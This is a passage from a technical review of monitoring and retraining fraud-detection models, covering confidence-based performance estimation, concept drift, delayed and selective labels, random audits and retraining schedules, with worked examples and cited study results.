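A perfect match like this is unlikely to happen by accident, but fraudsters have a reason to aim for it, since payments that look ordinary get past the filter.

### Estimating mistakes from confidence

Monitoring inputs is an indirect way to check whether a model still works. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that it leads companies to retrain when they don't need to. They prefer to estimate the model's accuracy directly from its confidence in its predictions. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extend the idea to the measures that matter when one class is rare. They call the method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE).

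Estimating a model's performance without labels relies on calibration. A fraud model is calibrated if 30% of the payments it scores at 0.3 are fraudulent, and likewise for every other score. The scores can then stand in for the missing labels. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments and blocks ten of them, with an average score of 0.8. It should expect eight of the ten to be fraud and two to be false alarms. If the 990 payments it let through have an average score of 0.004, it should expect to have missed about four frauds. The estimated precision, which is the share of blocked payments that were fraud, is 8/10, or 80%. The estimated recall, which is the share of all fraud that the model caught, is 8/12, or 67%.

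CBPE also gives a range for each estimate, because the number of frauds among the blocked payments has a known distribution. If all ten payments had scored exactly 0.8, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 frauds, so the estimate is rough on a batch this small even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the gang makes 40 of the 990 payments that went through, as charity donations that the model scores at 0.004 like the rest. The real number of missed frauds is about 44, and the real recall is about 15%. But the estimate is still 67%, because it relies on scores from the same model that fails to recognize the new fraud, and those scores haven't changed. Solozobov notes that under concept drift such estimates typically make the model look better than it is.

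Less dramatic changes can spoil calibration too. When the overall fraud rate rises, the old scores are too low, and so is the estimate of missed fraud. Calibration can also fail when only the mix of payments changes. A score of 0.02 may cover two kinds of payment, one with a true risk of 0.01 and the other 0.03. If the second kind becomes more common, the average risk rises above 0.02. In experiments where only the inputs shifted, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues often found that the error of the accuracy estimate rose roughly in line with the calibration error.

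The bank can restore calibration by refitting the scores to recent labelled payments, but then it needs labels again. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the same kind of estimate to safety classifiers, describes calibration between refits as an assumption.

Another approach, importance weighting, counts each old labelled payment more or less heavily to match today's mix. Suppose online groceries were 5% of the labelled payments and are 20% of payments now. Each old grocery payment then counts four times, and every other payment counts 0.84 times. If the model was wrong on 6% of groceries and 2% of everything else, its estimated error rate goes from 2.2% to 2.8%. This works well for the lockdown, where groceries are as risky as before. It fails for the charity trick, because the old labels describe donations as they were before the gang arrived. *Counterfactual Model Testing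 Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimates without labels commonly assume that P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, is unchanged.

Estimating a model's performance without labels requires some assumption about how the data has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows a bank's fraud rate and a few features to change together, provided that the other features relate to them as before. This assumption is more flexible, but the bank still can't check it without labels.

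### A trial on card payments

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 590,540 online card payments covering 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple model was trained on the first 30 days and then kept fixed. Over five further 30-day periods, three kinds of monitor tracked the model's scores, 52 input features and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov combined their readings with the number and age of the available labels into one health score between 0 and 1. A drift counted as detected if this score ended more than 0.05 below its value in an undisturbed run.

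Solozobov then altered the data in three ways. The first version added random noise to three features. The second added noise and flipped some labels. The third left the features unchanged but labelled more and more fraudulent payments "genuine". The table shows the model's real performance as F1, a single number that combines precision and recall.

| Change to the data | F1 in first period | F1 in fifth period | Periods in which monitors detected it |
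|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.142 | (comparison run) |
| Noise in three features | 0.179 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 0.171 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Labels only | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

In the first period, the noise set off a strong signal but did not harm the model. When only the labels changed, the model became useless, but the monitors gave the same readings as in the undisturbed run. They were certain to miss this change because detecting it requires labels, which they never use. The monitors detected noise with flipped labels perfectly, but only because of the noise.

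The trial has other limits. The model was already weak, and relabelling old payments only crudely imitates a gang making new ones. A real bank also has no undisturbed copy of its data to compare with.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans made through 2018, about 1.37 million in all. With no artificial disturbance, the overall alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011, and from 2012 on all four monitors were over their limits every year. An alarm was reasonable, since borrowers had changed and the default rate rose from 13% to as much as 27%, but an alarm that is always on can't draw attention to a new problem. Flipping up to a quarter of the labels changed none of the monitors' readings. Few lenders would keep a model for ten years without retraining, so this is more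 a stress test than a picture of normal practice.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation with 22 features. The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The label-free monitors gave occasional alerts, but these began before the drift and were unrelated to its size. A detector that used labels fired soon after the decline began if the labels arrived at once, and several steps later if they took a week. With the delays of months or years typical of mental-health outcomes, it never fired during the simulation.

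### Ways around the blind spot

Some methods look for indirect signs of concept drift. One runs a second model, trained on different data or built differently, and counts how often the two disagree. Another tracks how many payments fall close to the model's decision boundary. Solozobov expects disagreement to be the most useful signal against fraudsters, though the trial on card payments did not include it. But two models that learned from the same old fraud may both accept the charity donations, and a gang that imitates typical genuine payments will stay well away from the boundary.

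With labels, a bank can separate the two kinds of drift. Oda does this by training two classifiers to guess whether a case is old or recent. One receives only the inputs x, and the other also receives the correct answer y. If the inputs have moved, both can guess better than chance. If the second does better than the first, the answers must hold information about the date that the inputs don't, which means that P(y|x) has changed. In symbols, with Z marking a case as old or recent and I standing for the information that one quantity gives about another,

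I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right measures the shift in inputs and the second measures concept drift. The comparison fails if old and recent cases hardly overlap, because there are no similar cases whose answers could be compared. Oda's monitor reports this lack of overlap separately.

On the artificial streams, this monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drift and identified the type of drift correctly every time. It was slower than some competing methods, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. These results come from only 40 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

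Knowing which kind of change has occurred saves labels. When the rule linking inputs to answers changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so it was better to leave the model alone.

Oda also tested late labels. They did not affect detection of shifted inputs, but they delayed detection of concept drift. The monitor took 1,300 cases to detect the drift with prompt labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late.

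## How long does a fraud model wait for the truth?

A fraud team needs labels both to notice the charity trick and to train a model against it. Investigators' calls provide a few labels quickly. The rest come much later, from cardholders' complaints or by default when nobody complains.

The two streams differ greatly in size. In the larger of the two datasets that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, cardholders made about 185,000 online payments a day, and the bank's investigators could check about 100 cards. Even if each card yields several labels, these checks cover a tiny share of the day's payments.

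*Label delay* is the time between a payment's arrival and the arrival of its label. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) uses this definition in a study of fraud detection and states that the system has to store every payment until its label arrives.

### How late the labels are

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long a bank using a working system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards after an hour and 30% after a day. It blocked most within a week to ten days, and many studies therefore assume a delay of about that length. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks after the payment, when nobody had suspected them.

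Card networks limit how long a bank has to dispute a payment on a customer's behalf, which also limits how long fraud disputes can keep arriving. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, a table for users of its dispute-handling software, gives 120 calendar days for all five of Visa's fraud categories. Visa's own *updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* also uses 120 days, but for goods that never arrived because the merchant went bankrupt, and counts from the last date the customer expected them. A bank that wanted to be nearly sure no more fraud disputes were coming would therefore have to wait about four months.

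*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk at a company with several lines of business, tracks how many fraud reports have arrived 30, 60, 90 and 120 days after a payment. It covers payments made in April and May 2026 and uses the labels available in October, so its percentages leave out any fraud that nobody had reported by then. Every measured delay curve has this gap, including the one from Nguyen and colleagues, because fraud that is never discovered has no delay to measure. The share of fraud still hidden after a given number of days is therefore larger than the curves suggest.

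### Training on yesterday's payments

Suppose thieves compromise 200 cards on Monday. By Tuesday the bank has blocked about 60 of them, and the rest look ordinary. If the bank retrains its model that day and marks every undisputed payment as genuine, it will mislabel about 140 of the 200 compromised cards.

Suppose the thieves made one odd donation with each card, and 800 honest customers made similar donations that day. The true risk of such a donation is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, but in the training set it is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If the bank stops payments with a risk above 10%, a model trained on the labels available on Tuesday will accept these donations, which it would have stopped had the labels been correct.

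The example probably understates the bank's problem. The 30% is an average over all compromised cards, and investigators start with the cards that the current model scores highest, which favors familiar fraud. Suppose fraudsters used old tricks on 150 of the 200 cards and the donation trick on the other 50. The 60 cards that the bank blocks on the first day might include 58 from the first group and two from the second. Then 48 of the 50 fraudulent donations, or 96%, enter the training set as genuine.

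The bank can leave recent payments out of the training set until their labels settle, but the wait adds to the update lag. If a fraud trick lasts four weeks, a ten-day wait takes up more than a third of that time, and a 120-day wait ends three months after the trick does.

Only the "genuine" labels need the waiting period, since a confirmed fraud is unlikely to turn out genuine later. But if the bank added recent frauds to the training data at once and held back recent genuine payments, every example from the latest week would be a fraud. The model might then learn to treat anything typical of that week, such as a new shop or a holiday sale, as a sign of fraud.

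Test payments need settled labels too, and they must be later than the training data. If labels take ten days to settle and the bank tests on one week of payments, the training data has to stop 17 days before the present. After the test, the bank can add the test week to the training data and retrain. But the version it releases isn't the one it tested, and the training data still lacks the latest ten days.

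### Which payments get a label

The fast labels also come from an unrepresentative set of payments. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the classifier scores payments that the bank has already authorized, and investigators check those with the highest scores. In this alert and feedback loop, Monday's model determines which cardholders investigators call on Tuesday, and those calls supply the newest labels for the model that selects Wednesday's calls. If the charity donations score low, investigators never look at them, and the model learns nothing about them until cardholders complain.

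The loop can be broken by luck, because investigators go through all the recent payments on a card. If the gang tests a card with a donation and then buys a laptop with it, the call about the laptop leads investigators to label the donation as fraud too.

When the system refuses a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraud, because a payment that never goes through can't be disputed. The training data therefore contains no correction when the system turns away an honest customer. It also loses examples of the frauds that the model catches most reliably. After enough retraining, a later version might stop recognizing those frauds and let them through until complaints supply new examples.

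Missing labels also distort the bank's view of how well the model works. Suppose the system refuses 80 of 100 frauds and misses 20, so its recall is 80%. The 20 missed frauds eventually get labels through complaints. If the bank investigates a random 10% of refused payments, it will confirm about eight of the 80 frauds it refused. It then has about 28 labelled frauds, of which the model caught about eight, so recall appears to be about 29%.

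In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, Prati and de Faria (2026) found a distortion of about this size on 284,807 real card payments. They simulated a system in which flagged payments got no label unless a random 10% audit picked them. Recall computed from the available labels was about 43 percentage points too low, and delaying the labels hardly changed this.

In a direct comparison on artificial data, late labels alone moved measured recall by less than one point, while selective labels moved it by 43. The delay was short, about 25 steps against a measuring window of roughly 100, so the comparison understates the harm that longer delays can do. Delay can also distort the measurement if it differs between the classes. When positive cases got labels after 60 steps and negative cases after five, measured recall was 0.86 against a true value of 0.71.

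A model performs worse when it learns from late labels. Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets at seven levels of label delay, and according to Prati and de Faria, measured performance fell as the delay grew.

### One model for each stream

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), argued that a bank shouldn't mix investigators' feedback with the labels that arrive later. The feedback is recent, but there is little of it, and it covers only payments that the previous model flagged. It also contains a much higher share of fraud. If half of the alerts are correct, about half of the feedback is fraud, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. In a pooled training set, the feedback has little influence because the delayed labels far outnumber it.

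Their design trains one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averages their probabilities. Each classifier is a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees. In tests on two sets of real payments, the averaged model's alerts were much more precise than those of a pooled model.

In the later study that described the five-layer system, the same group tested it on more than 75 million online payments. One dataset runs from September 2013 to January 2014 and the other from August 2014 to May 2015. The researchers assumed that delayed labels arrive after seven days and that investigators check 100 cards a day, then counted how many of those 100 cards were compromised.

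| What the model learned from | Compromised cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Compromised cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, in separate models | 35 | 37 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| All labels with no delay (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 |

When labels arrive a week late, the model catches four or five fewer compromised cards a day than a hypothetical model that gets every label immediately. The separate models did better than even the model with immediate labels.

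That result makes sense because investigators use only the top of the ranking. The feedback consists of payments that an earlier model put near the top, so a model trained on it learns the distinctions that matter there. Over all payments, the feedback model was the worst of the five. In 2014–15, it ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the model with no delay. Part of its advantage at the top of the ranking may also come from having more history, since it learned from 15 days of data and the model with no delay from seven.

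The researchers repeated the test with a delay of 15 days and added a model that they trained once and never updated. In 2014–15 this frozen model found 23 compromised cards a day, and a model retrained every day on delayed labels found 24. In 2013–14 the figures were 20 and 24. The separate models found 38 in both periods. Retraining on delayed labels alone therefore found only one to four more cards a day, and most of the pipeline's benefit came from the investigators' calls.

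The separate models also handled sudden change better. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built ten datasets with an abrupt shift in the middle by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the shift, the number of compromised cards found fell by 7.7% with the separate models and by 12.5% with delayed labels only.

They suggest that more feedback improves the model, and that companies could use the results to decide whether to hire more investigators. When investigators checked 300 cards a day instead of 100, the separate models found 48% of the compromised cards they could have found, up from 40%. But the model that learned only from delayed labels improved by as much, from 26% to 35%, although its training data didn't depend on the investigators. Most of the gain probably came from checking more cards.

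### Correcting for labels that haven't arrived

Instead of waiting, a bank can treat an undisputed payment as unknown. This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which a fraud label is reliable but its absence proves nothing. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) writes η for the chance that a fraud goes unrecorded. If p is the true probability that a case is fraudulent, the probability that the records show it as fraud is

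(1 − η) · p

On Tuesday η is 0.7, so a donation with a true risk of 20% appears in the records with a risk of 0.3 × 20% = 6%. Dividing by 0.3 recovers the 20%.

η is hard to find because the records show only the product of the true risk and 1 − η. A recorded risk of 6% could mean a true risk of 20% with 70% of frauds missing, or a true risk of 12% with half missing. The paper estimates η together with the risks. A bank can also model the delay itself by using its past cases to estimate F(a), the share of frauds that come to light within a days. For payments that are a days old, η is 1 − F(a). A fraud confirmed after one day then counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.3 frauds, and one confirmed after a month counts as little more than one.

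The correction works if every fraud is equally likely to stay hidden. The paper assumes this, but the feedback loop makes that assumption false. In the example with two confirmed donations out of 50, the correction raises the estimate from two to about seven, which is still far too low for the new trick because the delay curve mostly describes old ones.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried importance weighting on their feedback model, giving each payment a weight inversely related to its chance of getting into the feedback. They used a slightly different random forest, and the number of compromised cards found fell from 32 to 26 in one dataset and to 25 in the other. Risky payments are the most likely to get into the feedback, so the weights gave the least influence to the payments that most resembled fraud. The same method worked when the researchers created a simpler bias by drawing the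 labelled payments at random from those over €500.

A bank that only wants to measure its model's performance can use the model's own estimate in place of each missing label until the real one arrives. Prati and de Faria found that the accuracy of this method depends heavily on calibration. When they used the model's raw scores, the estimated F1 on the card payments was 0.947, while the real value was 0.012. The model had flagged every payment that lacked a label, so each payment's high score counted as confirmation that the flag was right.

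When some labels were missing, recalibrating the scores on the labels that had arrived left recall only about one point too low on average over 15 runs. When labels were also late, the correction worked only partly, and recall was 14 points too low.

Gains in the models themselves have been modest. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method for learning from late labels that uses data from regions of the input space that have stayed stable. It raised accuracy on general data streams by 0.59% to 2.29%, depending on the underlying model.

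### Choosing which labels to request

Active learning means requesting the labels that would improve the model most, often those for the cases where its predictions are least certain. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, studied what happens when those labels arrive late. Until a label arrives, a standard method still treats nearly identical cases as uncertain and keeps requesting their labels. The paper's method provisionally estimates each pending label from the three nearest labelled cases, giving more weight to recent ones.

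The researchers tested their method on nine data streams with average delays of up to 300 steps. Accuracy fell as the delay grew, but their method consistently beat an existing one, even when they gave that method the true average delay. On three of the streams, requesting 25% of the labels worked almost as well as having all of them.

They also shifted label requests to the period just after a detected drift, when labels matter most. The system requests labels at four times the usual rate for 143 steps and then at half the usual rate for 857 steps, so the total number of labels doesn't change. This improved accuracy considerably. But the drift alarm monitors only the inputs, so it would miss a gang whose donations look just like genuine ones. None of the streams was fraud data, and the researchers created the drift in most of them by altering the inputs.

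Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider active learning infeasible in a bank because investigators have to concentrate on the most suspicious payments. Each call about an informative but probably genuine payment means one less call about a likely fraud. At the 0.24% fraud rate in their data, investigators who spent ten of their 100 daily checks on random payments would find a fraud about once every six weeks. A bank might accept that to get unbiased evidence, but it would be a very slow way to discover a new type of fraud.

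### Random audits

Random audits give a sound estimate of recall. In the example of the 80 refused frauds, the bank checked one in ten, so each of the eight that the audit confirms counts as ten. The estimate is then 80 caught and 20 missed, which brings recall back to 80%. In Prati and de Faria's tests on card payments, this weighting came within half a point of the true recall on average, with or without delay. They knew the exact audit probability because they had simulated the audit. In another test, the chance of an audit depended on the label, but the weighting didn't account for this, and the estimated recall was 23 points too high.

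The main obstacle is that fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the bank audits 10% of payments at random, it needs about 46,000 payments for a 99% chance of labelling at least one fraud. Real fraud also comes in bursts, which leaves longer gaps. In the card data that Prati and de Faria used, 38% of windows of 1,000 payments contained no fraud, compared with the 18% expected if frauds were spread at random.

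Audit results also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when a bank has enough recent evidence to let a model approve or block payments without a person. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate from old labels without assuming something about the unseen labels. Two banks could have identical payments, scores and audit results up to today, even if every recent payment the model approved was genuine at one and fraudulent at the other.

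The assumption that Deng adds is a limit L on how fast the risk can grow. The bank may automate a group of payments if

highest plausible error rate in the audits + L × average age of the audits ≤ the bank's limit

Suppose the bank tolerates 0.5% fraud among the payments it approves automatically, and assumes that the risk grows by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If the audits are 30 days old on average, the allowance for change uses up 0.3 points, and the audits have to show that the rate was below 0.2%. For a single test at 95% confidence, this takes about 1,500 audits with no fraud, compared with about 600 without the allowance. If the audits are 50 days old, the allowance uses up the whole limit, and no number of audits is enough.

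The bank has to choose L without evidence from the current period. Deng shows that if the bank sets L too low, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall times the average age of the audits. If a gang switches tactics overnight, a realistic L might be so large that only very recent audits count.

Deng tried the method on two sets of card payments and one of blockchain transactions, with simulated audits and L set to zero. It automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. People still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of cases, because they audited some automated decisions as well as handling the cases the method left to them. Fewer audits would reduce this work, but the bank would wait longer before it could automate anything. Even 24% would be about 45,000 reviews a day at the bank where investigators check 100 cards, so full audits suit businesses with fewer and larger transactions.

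### Watching what the card does next

A card often keeps working before a payment on it is labeled. Nguyen and colleagues found that within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further payment, and about 70% had at least three. Since about 70% of compromised cards were still undiscovered after a day, between 40% and 70% were both undiscovered and had at least three new payments to examine, or 80 to 140 of Monday's 200 cards.

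Later payments can settle a doubtful case. A first purchase in a foreign country looks suspicious, but if all the following purchases come from the same area, the cardholder is probably traveling. A run of rapid purchases after an odd one suggests fraud, because thieves tend to use a card as much as they can before the bank blocks it.

Nguyen and colleagues built a neural network that scores each payment again by reading the card's earlier and later payments in both directions. On more than 30 million real payments, it outperformed a version that used only earlier payments. It caught more compromised cards overall and more at their first fraud. The later payments helped most when the model used about equal numbers of earlier and later payments.

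The new score can move a card up the investigators' list, so that a confirmed label arrives days sooner. It can't prevent the first fraud, because the bank must approve or refuse that payment before any later ones exist. It would also do little against a gang that makes one small donation with each card and then waits a few weeks, because the only payments during the wait would be the owner's.

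## How often should a frozen model be retrained?

Once labels arrive, a bank has to decide when to train on them. It can retrain on a schedule (such as every night), whenever the model's recent error exceeds a threshold, or whenever a drift detector such as ADWIN raises an alarm.

The update lag includes the wait for labels as well as the wait for the next retrain. If a new fraud trick appears at a random moment, the next retrain is half an interval away on average. A bank that lets labels settle for ten days therefore starts training on the trick after about 13.5 days if it retrains weekly, or about 10.5 days if it retrains nightly. Retraining seven times as often shortens the lag by less than a quarter. If labels arrived immediately, the same change would cut the lag from 3.5 days to half a day.

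*Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) describes the trade-off in choosing a retraining interval for malware detectors. If the interval is long, the model can miss malware that circulates only briefly, and if it is short, the team retrains unnecessarily whenever the data change slowly. Because the pace of change is irregular, any fixed interval will sometimes be too long or too short, which is the argument for retraining when an alarm signals drift instead.

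### Schedules against alarms

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested that argument with 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a model classifies a long stream of cases one at a time and can be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times. Training and releasing a new version takes between 3 and 2,050 cases, during which the old model keeps deciding.

The artificial streams have 10,000 cases. Each case is a list of ten random numbers, and a weighted sum of them determines the correct answer. Halfway through, the weights change either all at once, gradually over 1,000 cases, or back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari also added these three kinds of drift to streams of 50,000 cases from two real sources. In LUFlow, a collection of network traffic, the model has to spot intrusions, and in a set of LendingClub loans, it has to predict default.

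In 1,596 of the runs, the model stayed frozen between retrains, as the bank's model does. The table gives the average accuracy in these runs after the drift began.

| When the model was retrained | Artificial, abrupt | Artificial, gradual | Artificial, recurring | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| On an error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
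| On an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

The schedule beat ADWIN by 9 points under abrupt drift and by 16 under gradual drift. Never retraining did about as well as chance on four of the five columns and much worse on network traffic. Dasari had only three versions of each real stream, compared with ten of each artificial one, so the real data are weaker evidence for the ranking.

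The error threshold failed because it reacted to noise. Dasari set it to trigger when the model got more than 27% of the last 200 cases wrong, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. By chance alone, the error rate over 200 cases varies with a standard deviation of about three points, so it exceeds the threshold roughly one time in seven when nothing has changed. With the 11-case delay, the rule used every retrain before the drift, and its accuracy under abrupt drift was 49.3%, almost the same as never retraining. With a 520-case delay, its accuracy rose to 71.7% because the rule couldn't start a new retrain while one was under way, which left some retrains for later.

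ADWIN triggered too few retrains under gradual drift. The error rate rose slowly, without the sharp contrast between older and newer results that ADWIN needs, so the frozen model received only 30% of its available retrains. The timing may also have hurt, because most recent cases still follow the old rule soon after a change, and a model trained on them learns mostly that rule.

The alarms did better when the rule kept switching back and forth, since they tended to fire just after each switch. But the threshold's four-point lead over the schedule was not statistically significant.

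ADWIN did even worse on fraud data. In a set of about 590,000 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, 190 of the 428 features had shifted by the second half. The shift did not consistently hurt the model, so Dasari left the data out of the main study. During setup, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations, because fraud was so rare that the record of errors was noisy.

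Retraining only when an alarm detects drift can work elsewhere. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compares retraining malware classifiers at every interval with retraining them only when the grouping of recent samples changed noticeably. Accuracy was comparable, and the second method skips retraining in quiet periods. Dasari's design also somewhat favors schedules, because every stream drifts in the middle, when a schedule always has retrains left.

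### When retraining takes longer than the interval

A retraining schedule can fail unnoticed if each retrain takes longer than the interval between scheduled starts. For example, a budget of 20 retrains over 10,000 cases allows one every 500 cases. If training takes 500 cases and release takes another 20, the retrain that starts at case 500 goes live at case 1,020. The pipeline is still busy when the next retrain is due at case 1,000, so the team skips it and starts again at 1,500. Every second retrain is skipped this way, so the team completes only about 10 of the 20.

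In general, if retraining is scheduled at interval I and the pipeline takes D, the model is actually retrained every I × ⌈D/I⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here that is 500 × 2 = 1,000. A bank whose "nightly" retrain takes 25 hours retrains every other night.

Lengthening the interval slightly, from 500 cases to 525, fixes the problem. Each retrain then finishes just before the next one starts, and the bank gets 19 retrains instead of 10. The average age of the model in use, counted from the start of its training, falls from about 1,020 cases to about 780. A bank with spare computers could also run two retrains at once, which Dasari's simulator did not allow.

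The schedule lost retrains when the delay rose from 11 cases to 520, but its accuracy fell by less than one point when the rule changed only once, because one well-timed retrain was enough. When the rule kept switching, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Fraud is probably closer to the second case, because fraudsters keep changing what they do.

### A model that learns from every case

In Dasari's other 2,337 runs, the deployed model also received an incremental update after every case, and the choice of policy no longer mattered. Dasari compared the policies with each other and with never retraining, 54 comparisons in all, and looked for differences of more than two accuracy points that were also large relative to the variation between runs. With a frozen model, 44 of the 54 comparisons met both criteria, but none did with incremental updates. All four policies then scored between 77.1% and 77.4%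 on the artificial data, between 95.7% and 96.2% on network traffic and between 70.2% and 71.5% on loans. Even a delay of 2,050 cases before a new version was ready made no difference, because the model had already adapted by then.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a retraining pipeline can replace adaptation inside the model. On network traffic, a model that updated itself and never went through a full retrain got 96.0% of cases right after the drift, compared with 84.4% for a frozen model retrained on a schedule. The gap was almost 12 points on the artificial data. The frozen model came close only on the loan data, at 70.4% against 71.5%. A team that cared only about accuracy would let the model update itself, but every change would then take effect without a test.

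How far this carries over to fraud depends on two features of the study. Dasari used a linear model, which can be updated after a single case with little computation, and a linear rule also generated the answers in the artificial data. In the artificial tests of *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, performance depended heavily on how well the model suited the data. When a linear rule separated the classes, a logistic regression updated after every case was the best of 13 models. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 94.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a regularly retrained XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. When the classes followed rules better suited to trees, the logistic regression scored 58.3% and XGBoost 97.4%.

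Dasari also gave the model each correct answer immediately after its prediction, and says label delay is the most important thing to add. The same comparison of incremental and batch learning includes a real case with late labels, using about 6.5 million account numbers that bank customers added as new transfer recipients. The model had to predict whether a fraudster would use the account within 30 days. Most frauds were discovered within days, but the bank labelled an account genuine only after the full 30. An incremental model could therefore learn from September's frauds in September, while a model retrained monthly could not learn from them until early November.

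XGBoost, retrained monthly on the latest three months of labelled data, still consistently beat the best incremental model over eight months of testing. Having enough fraud examples mattered more than getting them early. A month contained roughly 500 frauds among 540,000 accounts, and training on three months instead of one improved the average score by up to 22%. On average, a model trained once on three months of data and never updated beat one retrained every month on the latest month alone. Frequent retraining can therefore make a model worse if each new version is trained on too little data. These results come from one dataset, but it is much closer to a bank's situation than Dasari's streams are.

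### Does the next retrain pay for itself?

A bank that retrains on a schedule still has to choose the interval. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat this as a comparison of costs. Let c be the cost of one retrain, including computing, staff time and testing. Let N be the number of decisions in each period, e the cost of one mistake, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> the expected error rate in period t of whichever version is then in use. Over T periods with R retrains, the total cost is

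c · R + e · N · (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>T</sub>)

The ratio α = c/(eN) expresses the cost of a retrain in units of error. Suppose a bank makes N = 10,000 decisions a week about suspicious payments, a mistake costs e = $50 and a retrain costs c = $20,000. Then eN is $500,000 and α is 0.04, so a retrain costs as much as four extra percentage points of error for a week. Suppose also that a new version gets 10% of these decisions wrong in its first week, and that its error rate rises by two percentage points each week after that.

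| Retrains over four weeks | Error rate by week | Cost of mistakes | Cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% | $260,000 | $0 | $260,000 |
| One, before week 3 | 10%, 12%, 10%, 12% | $220,000 | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Three, before weeks 2, 3 and 4 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |

Over the four weeks, retraining every week costs the bank as much as never retraining, and retraining once in the middle costs the least. If each retrain cost $5,000, weekly retraining would be cheapest. At $50,000, it would be cheapest not to retrain at all.

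If the error rises steadily by d each week, as it does here, and the bank retrains every k weeks, the long-run average extra cost per week, in units of error, is d(k − 1)/2 + α/k. This is smallest at k = √(2α/d), which is two weeks in this case. Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when the cost of a retrain falls to a quarter.

Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of retrains that holds even without a steady decline. If one more period of data never changes a model's error by more than L, the best plan has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. In the example this is 4 − √2, or about 2.6, so the bank can rule out three retrains without knowing anything else about the future. If the limit is below one, the bank shouldn't retrain at all.

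Nobody knows the future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from a short record of how earlier versions did on later data. A simple regression predicts the error from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them, and measures of how much the data have shifted, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then calculates a pessimistic cost for each option, which the bank should exceed only one time in 20, and retrains if retraining has the lower one. Suppose keeping the old model has an expected cost of $250,000 and a pessimistic cost of $300,000, while retraining has an expected cost of $255,000 and a pessimistic cost of $275,000. The method would retrain, although the expected cost is slightly higher.

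Across a range of retraining costs, this method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on flight delays. On the Australian electricity price dataset, when retraining was expensive, a planner with perfect knowledge of the future never retrained and the method almost never did, while ADWIN still retrained about once per run because it ignores the cost of retraining. When retraining was cheap, the planner retrained 5.6 times on average and got 83% of cases right. The method retrained 2.5 times and got 75% right, which was better than any other method but well below the planner.

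Three of the researchers work on risk models at Cash App, a payment service. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* recommends the method to teams short of computing power or staff, and notes that models for catching bad activity face opponents. Opponents can also make the forecast wrong, because it extends the decline that earlier versions showed. If a gang switches to charity donations overnight, the error can rise from 12% to 30% in a week for which the forecast was 14%. The forecast adjusts only after the labels reveal the jump, so it has the same label delay as the rest of the pipeline. The cost formula also assumes that a new version is ready as soon as the bank decides to retrain.

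### Rolling back

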